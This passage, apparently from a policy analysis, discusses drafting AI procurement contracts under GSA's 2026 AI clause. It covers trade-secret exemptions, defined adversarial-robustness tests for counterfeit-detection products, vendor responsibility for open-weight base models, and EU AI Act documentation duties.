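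Trade secrets are a reasonable concern because documents about a model can help competitors as well as attackers. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft already exempted trade secrets from the duty to supply documents. The final clause also confirms that contractors keep their existing commercial technology, and it calls for a summary of recorded steps instead of an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

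A vendor could undermine the evasion terms by using such an exemption to withhold its list of output fields, so the buyer should rule this out in the contract. Keeping the list secret protects little, because any customer can see the fields by using the service. The weights deserve more protection, and testing on the vendor's own servers provides it.

Contractors also fear open-ended tests. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, asked for a defined period to correct problems before the government could terminate a contract. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supports testing for bias but questions what "unsolicited ideological content" means. A promise to withstand "adversarial attacks" would be just as vague. The contract can avoid this vagueness by stating the kinds of attack, the perturbation and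 query budgets, the number of photographs and the pass mark. The buyer can still keep the test photographs secret.

The hardest objection concerns suppliers that the contractor doesn't control. National Law Review pointed out that the March draft held contractors responsible for AI providers, even though they might have no contract with those providers and no realistic way to make them comply. The software industry association BSA wanted to exempt companies that only provide a language-model service, unless they build and run a custom system for the government, arguing that such companies probably couldn't comply. PSC called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable, and ACT wanted to exclude those developers if they don't host a service.

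Nvidia proposed that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted this. A developer that publishes weights and never handles government data now appears to fall outside the duties that contractors must pass down, though the contractor is still responsible for the product it sells. Under the final clause, contractors also do not have to pass down foreign-control requirements for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and data as well as the weights. They must still pass them down for models released with only the weights.

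That outcome is reasonable for evasion attacks. The vendor chose the base model, can replace it, and decides which of its outputs reach customers. If the contract excused the vendor for every fault in the base model, the public body would bear a risk it had even less power to control. The vendor can't guarantee that an open-weight developer's next release will resist attacks, and it may never receive a warning about the current one, but it can promise to watch for published attacks, test the product against them and replace the model within an agreed time.

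EU law gives vendors some help in getting information and access from large suppliers. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to give companies that build on them technical documentation, including the format of inputs and outputs. Open-source models are largely exempt. For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the Act will also require a written agreement in which most component suppliers specify the information and technical access they will provide. A vendor of an ordinary counterfeit filter has no such right and must negotiate for technical access. A small vendor may fail to get it from a large model provider. The public body can then accept query and transfer tests alone, or pay more for a product whose vendor holds the weights.
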